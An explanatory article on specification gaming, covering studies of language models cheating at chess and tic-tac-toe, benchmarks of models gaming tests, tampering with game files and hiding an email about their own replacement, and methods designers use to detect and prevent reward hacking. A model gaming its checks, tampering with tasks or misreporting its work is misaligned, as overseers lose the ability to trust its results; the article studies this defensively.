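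Another approach checks a program's judgement against exact answers. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) uses programs that prove whether a group of stones can survive, and analyses 83 solved problems on the full-sized board. Such proofs could identify a misjudged group without building an attacker, but only in positions simple enough to solve.

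Some smaller games have exact answers for every position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested AlphaZero, the self-play method on which KataGo's training is based, on Chomp. Players take turns removing part of a rectangular grid, and whoever has to take the last, poisoned square loses. In the recorded games on 9 × 9 and 10 × 10 boards, AlphaZero found the perfect move in every winning position it had. It matched the perfect move only 60.9% of the time on a 9 × 10 board and 47.4% on a 10 × 11 board. One side can force a win from any position in Chomp, so a single mistake by that side is enough to lose to a perfect opponent. AlphaZero became consistently accurate only late in the game, when much of the board was gone.

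## Chess: language models that change the game instead of playing it

In early 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI systems, asked several language models to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Some tried to tamper with the game instead of outplaying the engine. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which learned its exploit over many attempts, these models had not been trained on this game. The exploit appeared when people used the finished models.

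### An exploit that no reward in the game taught

A language model first learns from large amounts of internet text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as mathematics and coding, as Dharna and colleagues describe. Models that learn to write out intermediate steps before answering are called reasoning models. In the chess test, a model received its task in words and acted by typing computer commands. The same model could also have fixed a program or answered a question.

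The model receives no reward during the game and its network does not change, so the definition of a hackable reward, which compares returns, doesn't apply directly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a definition that does apply, under which a model games its specification when it takes an action that its developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on whatever test is used to judge the result. The paper separates this from reward hacking in training, though one may lead to the other.

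These exploits are harder to catch early. The StarCraft researchers could compare returns with win rates during training, but a model that tampers with the first chess game it is given leaves no such record. It also may not need trial and error to find the exploit. Klein reports in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that when Palisade's researchers asked language models how they would win against an engine, the answers included getting moves from another engine and altering the game program.

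### The Palisade study

The models played Black. According to Fortune (2025), Palisade gave them command-line access to a computer so they could enter their moves. Each model also had a scratchpad, a text box for its reasoning that the researchers could read.

The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February 2025. López reports in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. The other models he lists, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview, did not try to cheat without prompting. Only o1-preview won by cheating, in 6% of games, so about one in six of its attempts succeeded. Even with only 200 trials per model, the margin of error on o1-preview's 37% would be about 7 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap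 between it and DeepSeek R1.

Models tried consulting a second copy of the chess engine, replacing their opponent or changing the recorded position of the pieces. In one losing game, o1-preview wrote that the task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", according to Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025). It then rearranged the board in its favour, and the engine resigned.

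The wording of the task strongly affected whether models cheated. The instruction described the engine as "powerful", and The Decoder reports that the researchers thought this word alone was enough to make o1-preview tamper with the game. Klein writes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never cheated at first, but did so more than two-thirds of the time when told that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". The Decoder instead reports that these two models tried to cheat only after the researchers specifically suggested it. If Klein is right, making an honest win look hopeless was enough to get them to cheat without anyone suggesting it.

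These rates all come from model versions that developers have since replaced. Klein notes that even the full release of o1, which followed o1-preview, did not cheat in this way.

### Was the task impossible?

None of these models could realistically beat Stockfish by playing chess. Their only options were to lose or tamper, so the test cannot show whether they would have chosen an honest win if one had been possible.

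Malmqvist's *Winning at All Cost* (2025) reports the same problem in tic-tac-toe. The models faced a program that plays perfectly, so the best result they could get by playing fairly was a draw. They altered the state of the game more often than its rules or the opponent. When instructed not to lose, they frequently quit the game. Quitting literally satisfied the instruction, but they could also have satisfied it by playing carefully for a draw.

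In January 2026, Gerson and Aditya published preliminary experiments that gave models a legitimate alternative to tampering with the game. They adapted Palisade's chess test and added a version of tic-tac-toe that requires four in a row on a six-by-six board. The model gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or loss. It could request the best next move as a hint, but each hint carried a penalty that the researchers varied. Before the scored game, the model read the game program and played a practice game, which showed it how strong the opponent was.

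GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly took hints when the point penalty was small and cheated more as it grew. At a penalty of 11 points, where winning with a hint scores no better than losing, they almost never took one. Gemini 3 Pro cheated most readily and GPT-5 least. In tic-tac-toe, o3 took hints less often than GPT-5 at every penalty, so it must have cheated in some runs even when the penalty was smallest. An impossible task therefore increases cheating but isn't necessary for it.

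Gerson and Aditya describe this as cost-benefit analysis. It need not involve any reluctance to cheat. Suppose that one hint, at a price of c points, is enough to win, that cheating works with probability p, and that a failed attempt means a loss. The hint then leads to a score of 10 − c, and cheating to an average of

10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1.

The hint is better when its cost in points, c, is below 11(1 − p), where p is the model's estimate of its chance of getting away with cheating. If p is 50%, the model should buy a hint that costs less than 5.5 points and cheat if it costs more. If p varied evenly between 0 and 100% from run to run, the share of runs with hints would fall linearly as the cost rose, reaching zero at 11 points. The measured trends were roughly linear, so doubt about whether cheating would work could produce them. The 20 runs at each cost were enough to show a trend but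 not its exact shape.

In some runs, o3 tried early on to read the opponent's code and failed. When the researchers restarted the run from just after that attempt, o3 cheated more often than when they restarted it from just before, even though it had learned nothing useful about the game in between. The arithmetic does not explain this effect, and GPT-5 did not show it.

### Was there a rule to break?

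Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected that Palisade had given the models a task and then accused them of cheating for using the moves available to them, which included rewriting the board. López reports that he called this accusation "anthropomorphizing wildly". David Joerg of Chess.com compared the test to asking how to get from one place to another without ruling out jetpacks. López adds that if the researchers had told the models to follow the rules and the models had still broken them, that would be an alignment problem, a failure to make the system act as its makers intend.

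One reply is that asking a model to play chess implies asking it to follow the rules. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety, argue that people rarely state such expectations. An interviewer, for example, expects a candidate's own work without having to list every forbidden act.

But their own results partly support Bergstrom. In September 2026, Dean Valentine published a chess test that asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues repeated it with one sentence changed to ask for a demonstration of "chess ability with other players", and cheating fell sharply. The new sentence makes it clearer that the agent's own play is being tested, but it also no longer describes the opponent as nearly unbeatable. The comparison therefore can't show whether agents had cheated because the rule was missing or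 because the task looked impossible. In either case, the older kind of instruction probably caused some of the cheating.

Palisade's researchers answered the related objection that most people would also cheat if they had the chance. Klein quotes them as wanting AI systems "to be trustworthy, to help humans, and not cheat them". That is a reason to care about the behaviour even if the model broke no stated rule, but it does not show whether the model misunderstood the request.

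### Did the models know it was unwanted?

Unlike the NetHack agents, a language model has been trained on a lot of text about its game and about cheating. The remark by o1-preview shows that its reasoning included the distinction between winning and winning fairly, but not that it expected the researchers to object. A person given the same instruction and access to the whole computer might have thought the task was a puzzle about finding any way to win.

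Phan and colleagues give a clearer example, from a different task, of a model acting against a norm it had just stated itself. They asked Claude Opus 5 to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After the checking program rejected seven designs, the model found a colleague's submission. According to a summary of its reasoning, the model thought that using the work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look at it, but its next command opened the file.

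A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of why it acts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that most developers of leading models release only summaries of this reasoning, or nothing at all. Gerson and Aditya make no claims about what motivated the models in their games. Adding an explicit ban is a more direct test, because a ban should stop a model that cheats only out of ignorance.

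### Eight tests outside games

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues wanted to know what makes models exploit their instructions. They considered single toy games like the chess test too narrow to answer this, so they built eight settings, none of which is a competitive game.

| Setting | What counts as an exploit |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones |
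| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant itself |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
| Coding, hard problems | The same |
| Multiple choice, scores revealed | Picking a wrong answer because the grader is said to favour it |
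| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Picking a harmful action because it is said to earn a high reward |

Every leading model tested exploited most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. The study appeared in May 2026, but these models date from 2025, so its rates are not current.

Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* suggested that reinforcement learning might be responsible for the cheating in the Palisade study, since it rewards a model for reaching a result by whatever means work, but added that nobody outside the companies could tell. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues provide evidence on this question by comparing four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first with further training that included reinforcement learning.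 The second model exploited the settings more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a 50% rise would raise a rate from 20% to 30%. DeepSeek R1, one of the two models that cheated at chess without prompting, exploited the settings 56% more often than DeepSeek V3, the model it came from.

The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training had used coding problems, so the models plausibly learned to exploit faulty tests there and then did the same in these settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's own account that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tailored code to particular tests, in some cases because training had rewarded this. If this is the general pattern, the exploits people notice when a model is in use begin as ordinary loopholes in training on a different task.

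The comparison cannot confirm this, because the researchers had no access to the training. Reinforcement learning may instead teach a general style of reasoning that happens to lead to exploits. It also makes models more capable, and some of the earlier models made too little progress in the harder settings to reach the exploit.

More reasoning at inference time had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison exploited the settings more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models exploited the settings at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it.

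### What instructions change

In the three settings where the task was impossible, the researchers gave models permission to skip it or stop. In chess, the equivalent would be permission to report that the engine is too strong. Exploits fell steeply for the OpenAI and xAI models, but stayed the same or rose slightly for the rest. The exploit rate fell much less in the coding settings than in data entry, where it dropped to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model.

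They also tried forbidding the specific exploit in each of the eight settings, for example by telling the customer service model to share the feedback link regardless of how the conversation had gone. This reduced exploiting in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The bans nearly eliminated invalid sales but again reduced exploiting less in coding. The researchers acknowledge that nobody could write such precise bans in ordinary use, because nobody would know all the exploits in advance.

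Phan and colleagues tested more general reminders, adding either "Don't cheat!" or a request that the agent do its own work. These often reduced cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked to do its own work. Not knowing what the user wants therefore explains some of the behaviour, but not all of it. These results also meet López's condition, because some models broke an instruction they had received.

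Telling agents not to cheat can make a test less informative about everyday use, where people seldom give that instruction. It can also lead agents to suspect that someone may be checking. Suspicion alone seems to make little difference, however, because agents that wrote that their honesty might be under test did not cheat less often.

### Results with 2026 models

*CheatBench* includes chess and Go games in which the agent plays another language model from a favourable position, so it has a realistic chance of winning honestly. During the game, the agent may find a clue that it can access a strong game-playing program. The benchmark counts trying to consult that program as cheating, but not merely noticing the clue. The first column below combines chess and Go, and the second averages the benchmark's ten categories.

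| Model | Cheating in board games | Average over all categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

These figures show that current models can cheat at board games even when their position isn't hopeless. They aren't directly comparable with Palisade's 37% and 11%, because the opponent, starting position, instructions and forbidden act all differ.

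Models that rarely or never cheat at games can still cheat often at other tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at chess or Go but cheated in every run in five other categories. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of games and in all the tests that involved preparing documents for clients. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score means only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted.

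A model's rate depends on its instructions and tools, including the software that connects it to the computer. The figures in the table were measured with each developer's own software. With a general-purpose alternative, GPT-6 Astra's rate in the board games rose from 25% to 57.5%, and that of Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, rose from 0% to 26.3%.

Phan and colleagues compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, with three later models on four tasks outside games. The later models cheated more, partly because they found more of the planted clues. But they also cheated more often once they had found one, so their greater skill at searching explains only part of the difference.

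## How designers find and prevent exploits

The designer of a racing agent can look for exploits before, during and after training. Finding them before training saves the most time and compute, because the designer can still change the reward without wasting a run.

### Test policies written by hand

Designers can test for a suspected exploit, such as circling, stalling, ramming or skipping a gate, by writing a short program that does it. They run the program in the simulator and compare its total reward with the reward for playing as intended. If the exploit earns more, the reward has a loophole.

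Suppose two equally fast cars race one lap through ten gates, with a 60-second limit. A car earns 2 points the first time it passes each gate and 10 for winning. It loses 5 for hitting the other car, 3 for each skipped gate, and 0.1 per second until it finishes or time runs out. The following comparison of five hand-written policies uses invented win rates and no discounting.

| Policy | Gates | Time | Share of races won | Return, win bonus 10 | Return, win bonus 20 |
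|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: drives a fast, clean lap | 10 | 40 s | 50% | 21 | 26 |
| Skip: cuts past gate five | 9 | 36 s | 90% | 20.4 | 29.4 |
| Ram: knocks the rival off, then drives the lap | 10 | 40 s | 90% | 20 | 29 |
| Circle: shuttles through gate one | 1 | 60 s | 0% | −4 | −4 |
| Stall: stays on the start line | 0 | 60 s | 0% | −6 | −6 |

With a bonus of 10 for winning, honest driving earns the highest average reward. If the designer finds the cars too passive and doubles the bonus, skipping and ramming both earn more than honest driving, although the penalties have not changed. Each foul wins 40 percentage points more often than honest driving, so every extra point of bonus adds 0.4 points more to a fouling car's average reward than to an honest car's. Skipping overtakes honest driving at a bonus of 11.5, and ramming does so at 12.5.

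Which policy scores higher also depends on the opponent. Against a faster car that beats the honest policy in four out of five races, honest driving earns only 18 points even with the original bonus, while ramming still earns 20 if it works as well as before. A designer should therefore run the test policies against several opponents, and calculate their returns with the discount factor used in training.

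Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tried this check on a simulated cleaning robot. The robot moves around a 25-cell grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry each piece to the bin or hide it under a rug, and its reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty. Osei wrote one policy that always hid dirt and another that always delivered it, then ran both on 20 random layouts. On average, the hiding policy scored 24.0 and delivered nothing, while the delivering policy scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 pieces. The reward did not favor real cleaning, and an agent that Osei later trained on it delivered nothing.

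Hand-written policies cover only the exploits a designer can imagine, and few designers would have thought of surfing on a box. A poorly written script can also make an exploit appear to score badly. For example, a scripted boat that mistimed its circles in the CoastRunners lagoon would earn less than a trained one. Even if the reward ranks the policies correctly, training may not find the best one, as happened with the drones that got stuck behind obstacles.

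### Measures that earn no reward

During training, a designer can log results the agent isn't rewarded for, such as finish rate, fouls and lap time, and compare them with the return.

| Return | Independent measures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Improve | The agent is learning the intended task |
| Rises | Worsen | The agent has found an exploit |
| Flat or falling | Improve | The reward leaves out something the designer values |
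| Falls | Worsen | Training has become unstable |

The second row shows the pattern that exposed shield farming in StarCraft. Designers can see it only if they log the right measure. In the invented race with a bonus of 20, an agent that switches from honest driving to ramming raises its return from 26 to 29 and its win rate from 50% to 90%, while its lap time and finish rate stay the same. Only a count of collisions, or of races the rival fails to finish, would reveal the problem. The fouls in the hand-written policies are therefore a good place to start when choosing what to log.

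A measure can lose its value once the designer starts to optimise it, which is a form of Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies proxy rewards and finds that the problem occurs with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards. If the designer adds a penalty for each recorded collision, the agent has a reason to find contact that the counter misses. Choosing the saved policy with the fewest collisions has a milder form of this effect, since some of the thousands of candidates will have been lucky. It helps to keep one measure, or one set of test races, unused until the final choice.

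Software can also stop a run automatically. *EvalStop* describes a scheduler for language-model training that ends a run when an evaluation score falls k times in a row and keeps the best saved version. The paper tests the scheduler on simulated runs, some of which involved reward hacking. Of the runs it stopped, 98% were hacking (precision), and it stopped 99% of all hacking runs (recall). These results may not carry over to real runs, where scores may fall less steadily.

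A higher k avoids most false alarms but lets the agent practise an exploit for longer. If a healthy run has levelled off and its scores vary only by independent noise, the chance that k + 1 consecutive scores fall at every step is 1/(k + 1)!, which is 1 in 24 for k = 3 and 1 in 720 for k = 5. A long run therefore has many chances to trigger a false alarm at k = 3.

### Sudden shifts in more capable agents

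A falling score is a useful warning only if it falls before much harm is done. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found early evidence that the drop can be abrupt. They built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights. Others measured a goal in the wrong way or covered only part of the task, for example by measuring traffic speed only near one junction.

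Pan and colleagues trained agents with networks of different sizes, the largest between 100 and 10,000 times larger than the smallest. Five of the nine proxies eventually led to lower true reward. In four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed sharply at a particular network size, a change they call a phase transition.

In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged the car they controlled onto a motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. With 20 cars already on the motorway, for example, all 21 might travel at 24 metres per second if the car merges. If it stops, the other 20 might travel at 27, which raises the average to 25.7 even though one car never arrives. A designer who tested only small networks would have missed this exploit.

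Longer training or finer control could make agents better at exploiting a proxy, even without large networks. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that penalised jerky flight too little raised the true reward at first, then lowered it. In traffic, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed about the same.

The proxies did not have to be obviously wrong to be exploited. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward in four cases, and it was negative only in the traffic task that rewarded speed. A high correlation across ordinary behaviour is weak evidence that the two rewards will agree on the unusual behaviour that earns the highest proxy reward.

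More capable agents sometimes did better. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game's score, but one training reward encouraged the plane to survive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, which let them survive without playing.

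### How well automatic detectors work

Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could detect the harmful policies without access to the true reward. They gave the detector a trusted policy with acceptable results. At regular intervals in a run, the detector compared the trusted policy's action probabilities with those of the policy under test, then summarised the differences by their average or range.

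The results below use AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing scores 50%. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of the distance between probability distributions.

| Task | Policies tested (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon distance | Range of Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
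| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, only part of the road measured | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed in place of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 88.1% |

No detector worked well on every task, and the samples were tiny. The 88.9% figure comes from pairing each of nine problematic policies with each of three acceptable ones. The detector ranked 24 of the 27 pairs correctly.

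The researchers' other measure, the F1 score, combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. On the merging task with the wrong weights, every detector had a best F1 score of 0.824. Flagging all ten policies without looking at them would give the same score, with 70% precision and 100% recall.

Even with more data, a large difference from a trusted policy would not reliably indicate an exploit, because a much better driver also behaves differently from a mediocre one. If designers penalise whatever a detector flags, they also train the agent to evade the detector. Pan and colleagues say that detectors used this way need to remain reliable under that training.

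A later study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), used much more data, with 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. It combined six detectors. One compared the proxy reward with the true objective, and the others checked for a drop in the correlation between the two, unusual sequences of three actions, implausible scores, strange reward patterns and interference with the reward code.

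Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of them. On these episodes, the combined detector had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. The researchers labelled the other 13,091 episodes by a vote among the detectors, so they rightly excluded those when measuring accuracy. They report two AUROC values for the combined detector, 0.808 and 0.863, without explaining the difference.

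Precision falls when exploits are rare. If these rates applied to all 2,156 episodes, the detector would find about 375 of the 459 that involved hacking and wrongly flag about 103 (6%) of the rest. If only 1% of episodes involved hacking, and recall and the false alarm rate stayed the same, just 12% of its alarms would be correct. A designer can raise the threshold for an alarm, which in the study increased precision to between 85% and 90% but cut recall to between 65% and 70%.

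The strongest of the six detectors needs to know the true objective, and removing that detector lowered the F1 score from 0.800 to 0.758. Designers who can measure the true objective this well could often reward it directly, or at least log it themselves. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harder to use where people disagree about the objective, as they often do about sportsmanship.

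Designers can look for exploits without fully defining the objective by changing something that should not matter to legitimate play. For example, they could move the three targets in the CoastRunners lagoon or slightly alter the angle of a barrier. If the return drops sharply, the policy probably depended on that detail. A harmless racing line can also fail this test, so someone still has to look at the behaviour.

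Designers need different checks for language models, because these models can edit files as well as play moves. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave models programming problems that they could cheat on by writing in the expected answers or changing the tests. Another language model was highly effective at identifying clear cases of cheating, while running extra hidden tests added little. In chess, designers could similarly examine the commands a model typed, since the final result would not show whether it had rewritten the board.

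### Tests after training

Cross-play, in which policies from separate training runs race each other, can reveal behaviour that doesn't appear against training partners. A designer races every pair and compares the results with races between policies that trained together. A large gap suggests that the policies rely on their partners' habits, as the drones with complementary racing lines did. A low collision count in self-play can also hide aggression. If a car never gives way but its training partners always do, it will avoid collisions until it races another car that never gives way.

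Even if an agent never fouls in testing, it may still foul at a low rate, and designers need more test races to rule out lower rates. If an agent fouls with probability p in each race, the chance of seeing no fouls in n independent races is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 300 clean races are consistent with a foul rate of up to about 1%. This limit applies only to opponents like those in the test, because a rival that discovers how to provoke the foul might do so in every race.

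A strict way to test a finished agent is to train an adversarial policy against it, as researchers did with KataGo. The adversary can be rewarded for something other than winning. To look for poor sportsmanship in a racing agent, a designer could reward the adversary whenever the agent is at fault for a collision under the stewards' rules. But the adversary might then learn to brake so abruptly that no driver could avoid hitting it. The designer should therefore check whether a careful driver could have avoided the collisions, and penalise the adversary for its own fouls.

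A search may miss a weakness because it was too short or started from the wrong kind of opponent. In Go, defences that stopped every known attack still failed against new ones.

People who know the sport should also watch replays. They should include a random sample, to see how the agent usually behaves, and the races with the highest returns or the largest gap between return and result, which are more likely to contain exploits. The StarCraft researchers had to watch their agents to discover that the agents were leaving the battlefield, and Sony AI relied on test drivers to choose its final policies.

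Reviewers may disagree. The three experts who labelled episodes for Shihab and colleagues agreed closely, with a κ of 0.847, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In the Gran Turismo comparison described earlier, viewers agreed about 79% of the time on which agent had driven better, which corresponds to a κ of 0.58 if they chose each agent equally often. The tasks differ, but these results suggest that people find it easier to recognise an obvious exploit than to judge close racing.

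### Penalties and limits

Designers usually respond to an exploit by adding a penalty, but it is hard to choose the right size. In the invented race with a win bonus of 20, honest driving earns 26 points. Without penalties, skipping a gate would earn 32.4 and ramming would earn 34, so the penalties must exceed 6.4 and 8 points respectively. Against the faster rival, honest driving earns only 20, so the penalty for ramming must exceed 14. The minimum penalty therefore depends on the opponent, and one large enough for every opponent may make the agent drive too cautiously.

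Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set a limit on fouls instead of a price. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for every skipped gate, and a limit d on its average. If J_R(π) is the average return of policy π and J_C(π) its average cost, the task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Algorithms often solve this by turning the limit into an adjustable penalty, using an expression called the Lagrangian:

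L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The multiplier λ is the price of a foul. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and changing the price according to

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η sets the size of the change. If the agent fouls more often than the limit allows, the price rises. Otherwise it falls.

Suppose the designer replaces the fixed penalty for skipping with a limit of one skipped gate in 20 races, so d = 0.05. This example ignores ramming, sets η to 1, and assumes that the agent finds the best policy in every round of training. At first λ is 0 and the agent skips a gate in every race, which raises λ by 0.95 per round. After seven rounds λ reaches 6.65, which is more than the 6.4 points gained by skipping, so the agent stops skipping and λ falls by 0.05 per round. When λ drops below 6.4, the agent skips for one round and λ rises by 0.95 again.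 In the long run the agent skips in one round out of 20, which exactly meets the limit.

The designer never had to work out that skipping was worth 6.4 points. But the method limits the average number of fouls, so the agent, which uses its full allowance, could save its fouls for the most important races.

Setting d to 0 does not necessarily solve this. A learning agent will skip some gates by accident, and each skip raises the penalty λ. Since nothing lowers λ, it can grow until the agent avoids close racing. A designer can instead impose a hard constraint by making the foul impossible or ending the race as soon as it happens.

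Ending the race early can create a loophole. In the invented race, a beginner that stays on the start line for 60 seconds loses 6 points. If it drives straight to gate two and the simulator disqualifies it after five seconds, it loses only 0.5, so training would first teach it to skip gates. This advantage disappears if the simulator also deducts points for the unused time when it disqualifies a racer. The four-drone races avoided the problem because a drone that kept flying could expect to earn much more than it lost.

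### A demonstration with a cleaning robot

Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot that hides things under tables because its reward depends on visible clutter. Osei's cleaning grid is a small version of this problem. After the test with hand-written policies, Osei trained one agent on the sensor's reward and another with an added cost for hiding dirt or ending the episode with undelivered dirt. Apart from a shaping term based on a potential, the second agent's reward at each step was

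r = (change in the sensor's count) − λ × cost,

with λ fixed at 2. This is an ordinary penalty in Lagrangian form, because the price did not adjust during training.

| | Sensor reward only | With the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces hidden | 2 | 0 |
| Pieces delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |

Besides receiving the penalty, the second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of every training batch. In an earlier attempt, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations and performance fell back towards that of the first agent, so the penalty alone was probably not enough. Both agents trained and were tested on a single layout, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform in other rooms.

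The study's main theoretical result is an exact identity. Each piece of dirt that stops looking dirty has reached the bin, gone under a rug or remained in the robot's possession, so over a whole episode

increase in sensor count = deliveries + cost.

Osei reports that this held for both agents. The second agent's count rose by 3, with 2 deliveries and a cost of 1. Since it hid nothing, it must have been holding a piece of dirt at the end, although the discussion describes its policy as free of such behaviour. The first agent's final count of 23 implies a rise of 3 from the starting count of 20, but the check of the identity uses a rise of 2.

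The identity explains why the penalty can work so well here. Without discounting or shaping, the total reward is

deliveries + cost − λ × cost = deliveries − (λ − 1) × cost.

With λ at 1, this is the number of deliveries, which is the true reward. The agent never receives that number directly, but the designer has supplied the missing information through the cost. A racing designer who could count every foul this accurately could easily write a suitable penalty, but Sony AI had no such count.

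Osei also derives a guarantee that if the cost can never exceed K, deliveries must be at least the rise in the sensor count minus K. Osei does not test an agent with this limit. The guarantee would also hold for a robot that did nothing, since its count would not rise.

Shihab and colleagues compared several kinds of prevention in their own simulated tasks.

| Method | Reduction in hacking | Loss of performance |
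|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing the reward | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| Constraining behaviour | 28.1% | 5.7% |
| Rewarding several objectives | 41.3% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial training | 47.8% | 8.4% |
| All four | 54.6% | 9.1% |

If the four methods had worked independently, together they would have removed about 85% of the hacking. The actual reduction was smaller, which suggests that they mostly prevented the same exploits. The researchers expect worse results outside controlled tests, partly because agents may learn to avoid detection.

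### Repairing the simulator and changing the rules

When an exploit depends on a bug, repairing the simulator is usually better than adding a penalty. A simulator bug let the Riverraid agents stop their plane. If the designer left the bug in place and ended the game whenever the plane stood still for too long, an agent might learn to move the plane briefly just before the time limit. Repairing the bug removes the reason to stop, but the designer then has to retrain the agent, because a policy that relied on the bug may be useless without it.

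Varying the simulator from race to race can help prevent agents from exploiting bugs that nobody has found. If the angle or thickness of a barrier changes, a car can no longer reliably slip through at one exact angle. But variation does little against a flaw present in every version, such as a missing rule about ramming, and too much of it makes legitimate racing harder to learn.

Fixing an exploit can introduce a new flaw. Making a barrier solid stops cars from driving through it, but if the simulator makes collisions too gentle, a car may use the barrier to turn without braking.

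Changing the rules works best when it removes the benefit of a foul. In the invented race, the designer could withhold the win bonus from any car that skips a gate. Skipping would then earn 11.4 points regardless of the bonus, so the designer would no longer have to recalculate the penalty after changing the bonus.

A similar rule for ramming is riskier. If a win counts only when both cars finish, a car gains nothing by knocking its rival out, but a car that is about to lose can cancel the result by stopping. Suppose the loser of a completed race receives −20. A trailing car that stops before the last gate with 20 seconds left loses 2 points for the missed gate and 2 for the extra time, but avoids the 20-point penalty. Designers could close this loophole by withholding the win bonus only from a car that caused the crash, but they would need a reliable way to judge fault.

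After any such change, the designer should rerun the hand-written policies and add one that reproduces the latest exploit. In this race, the new policy would make a losing car stop before the finish.
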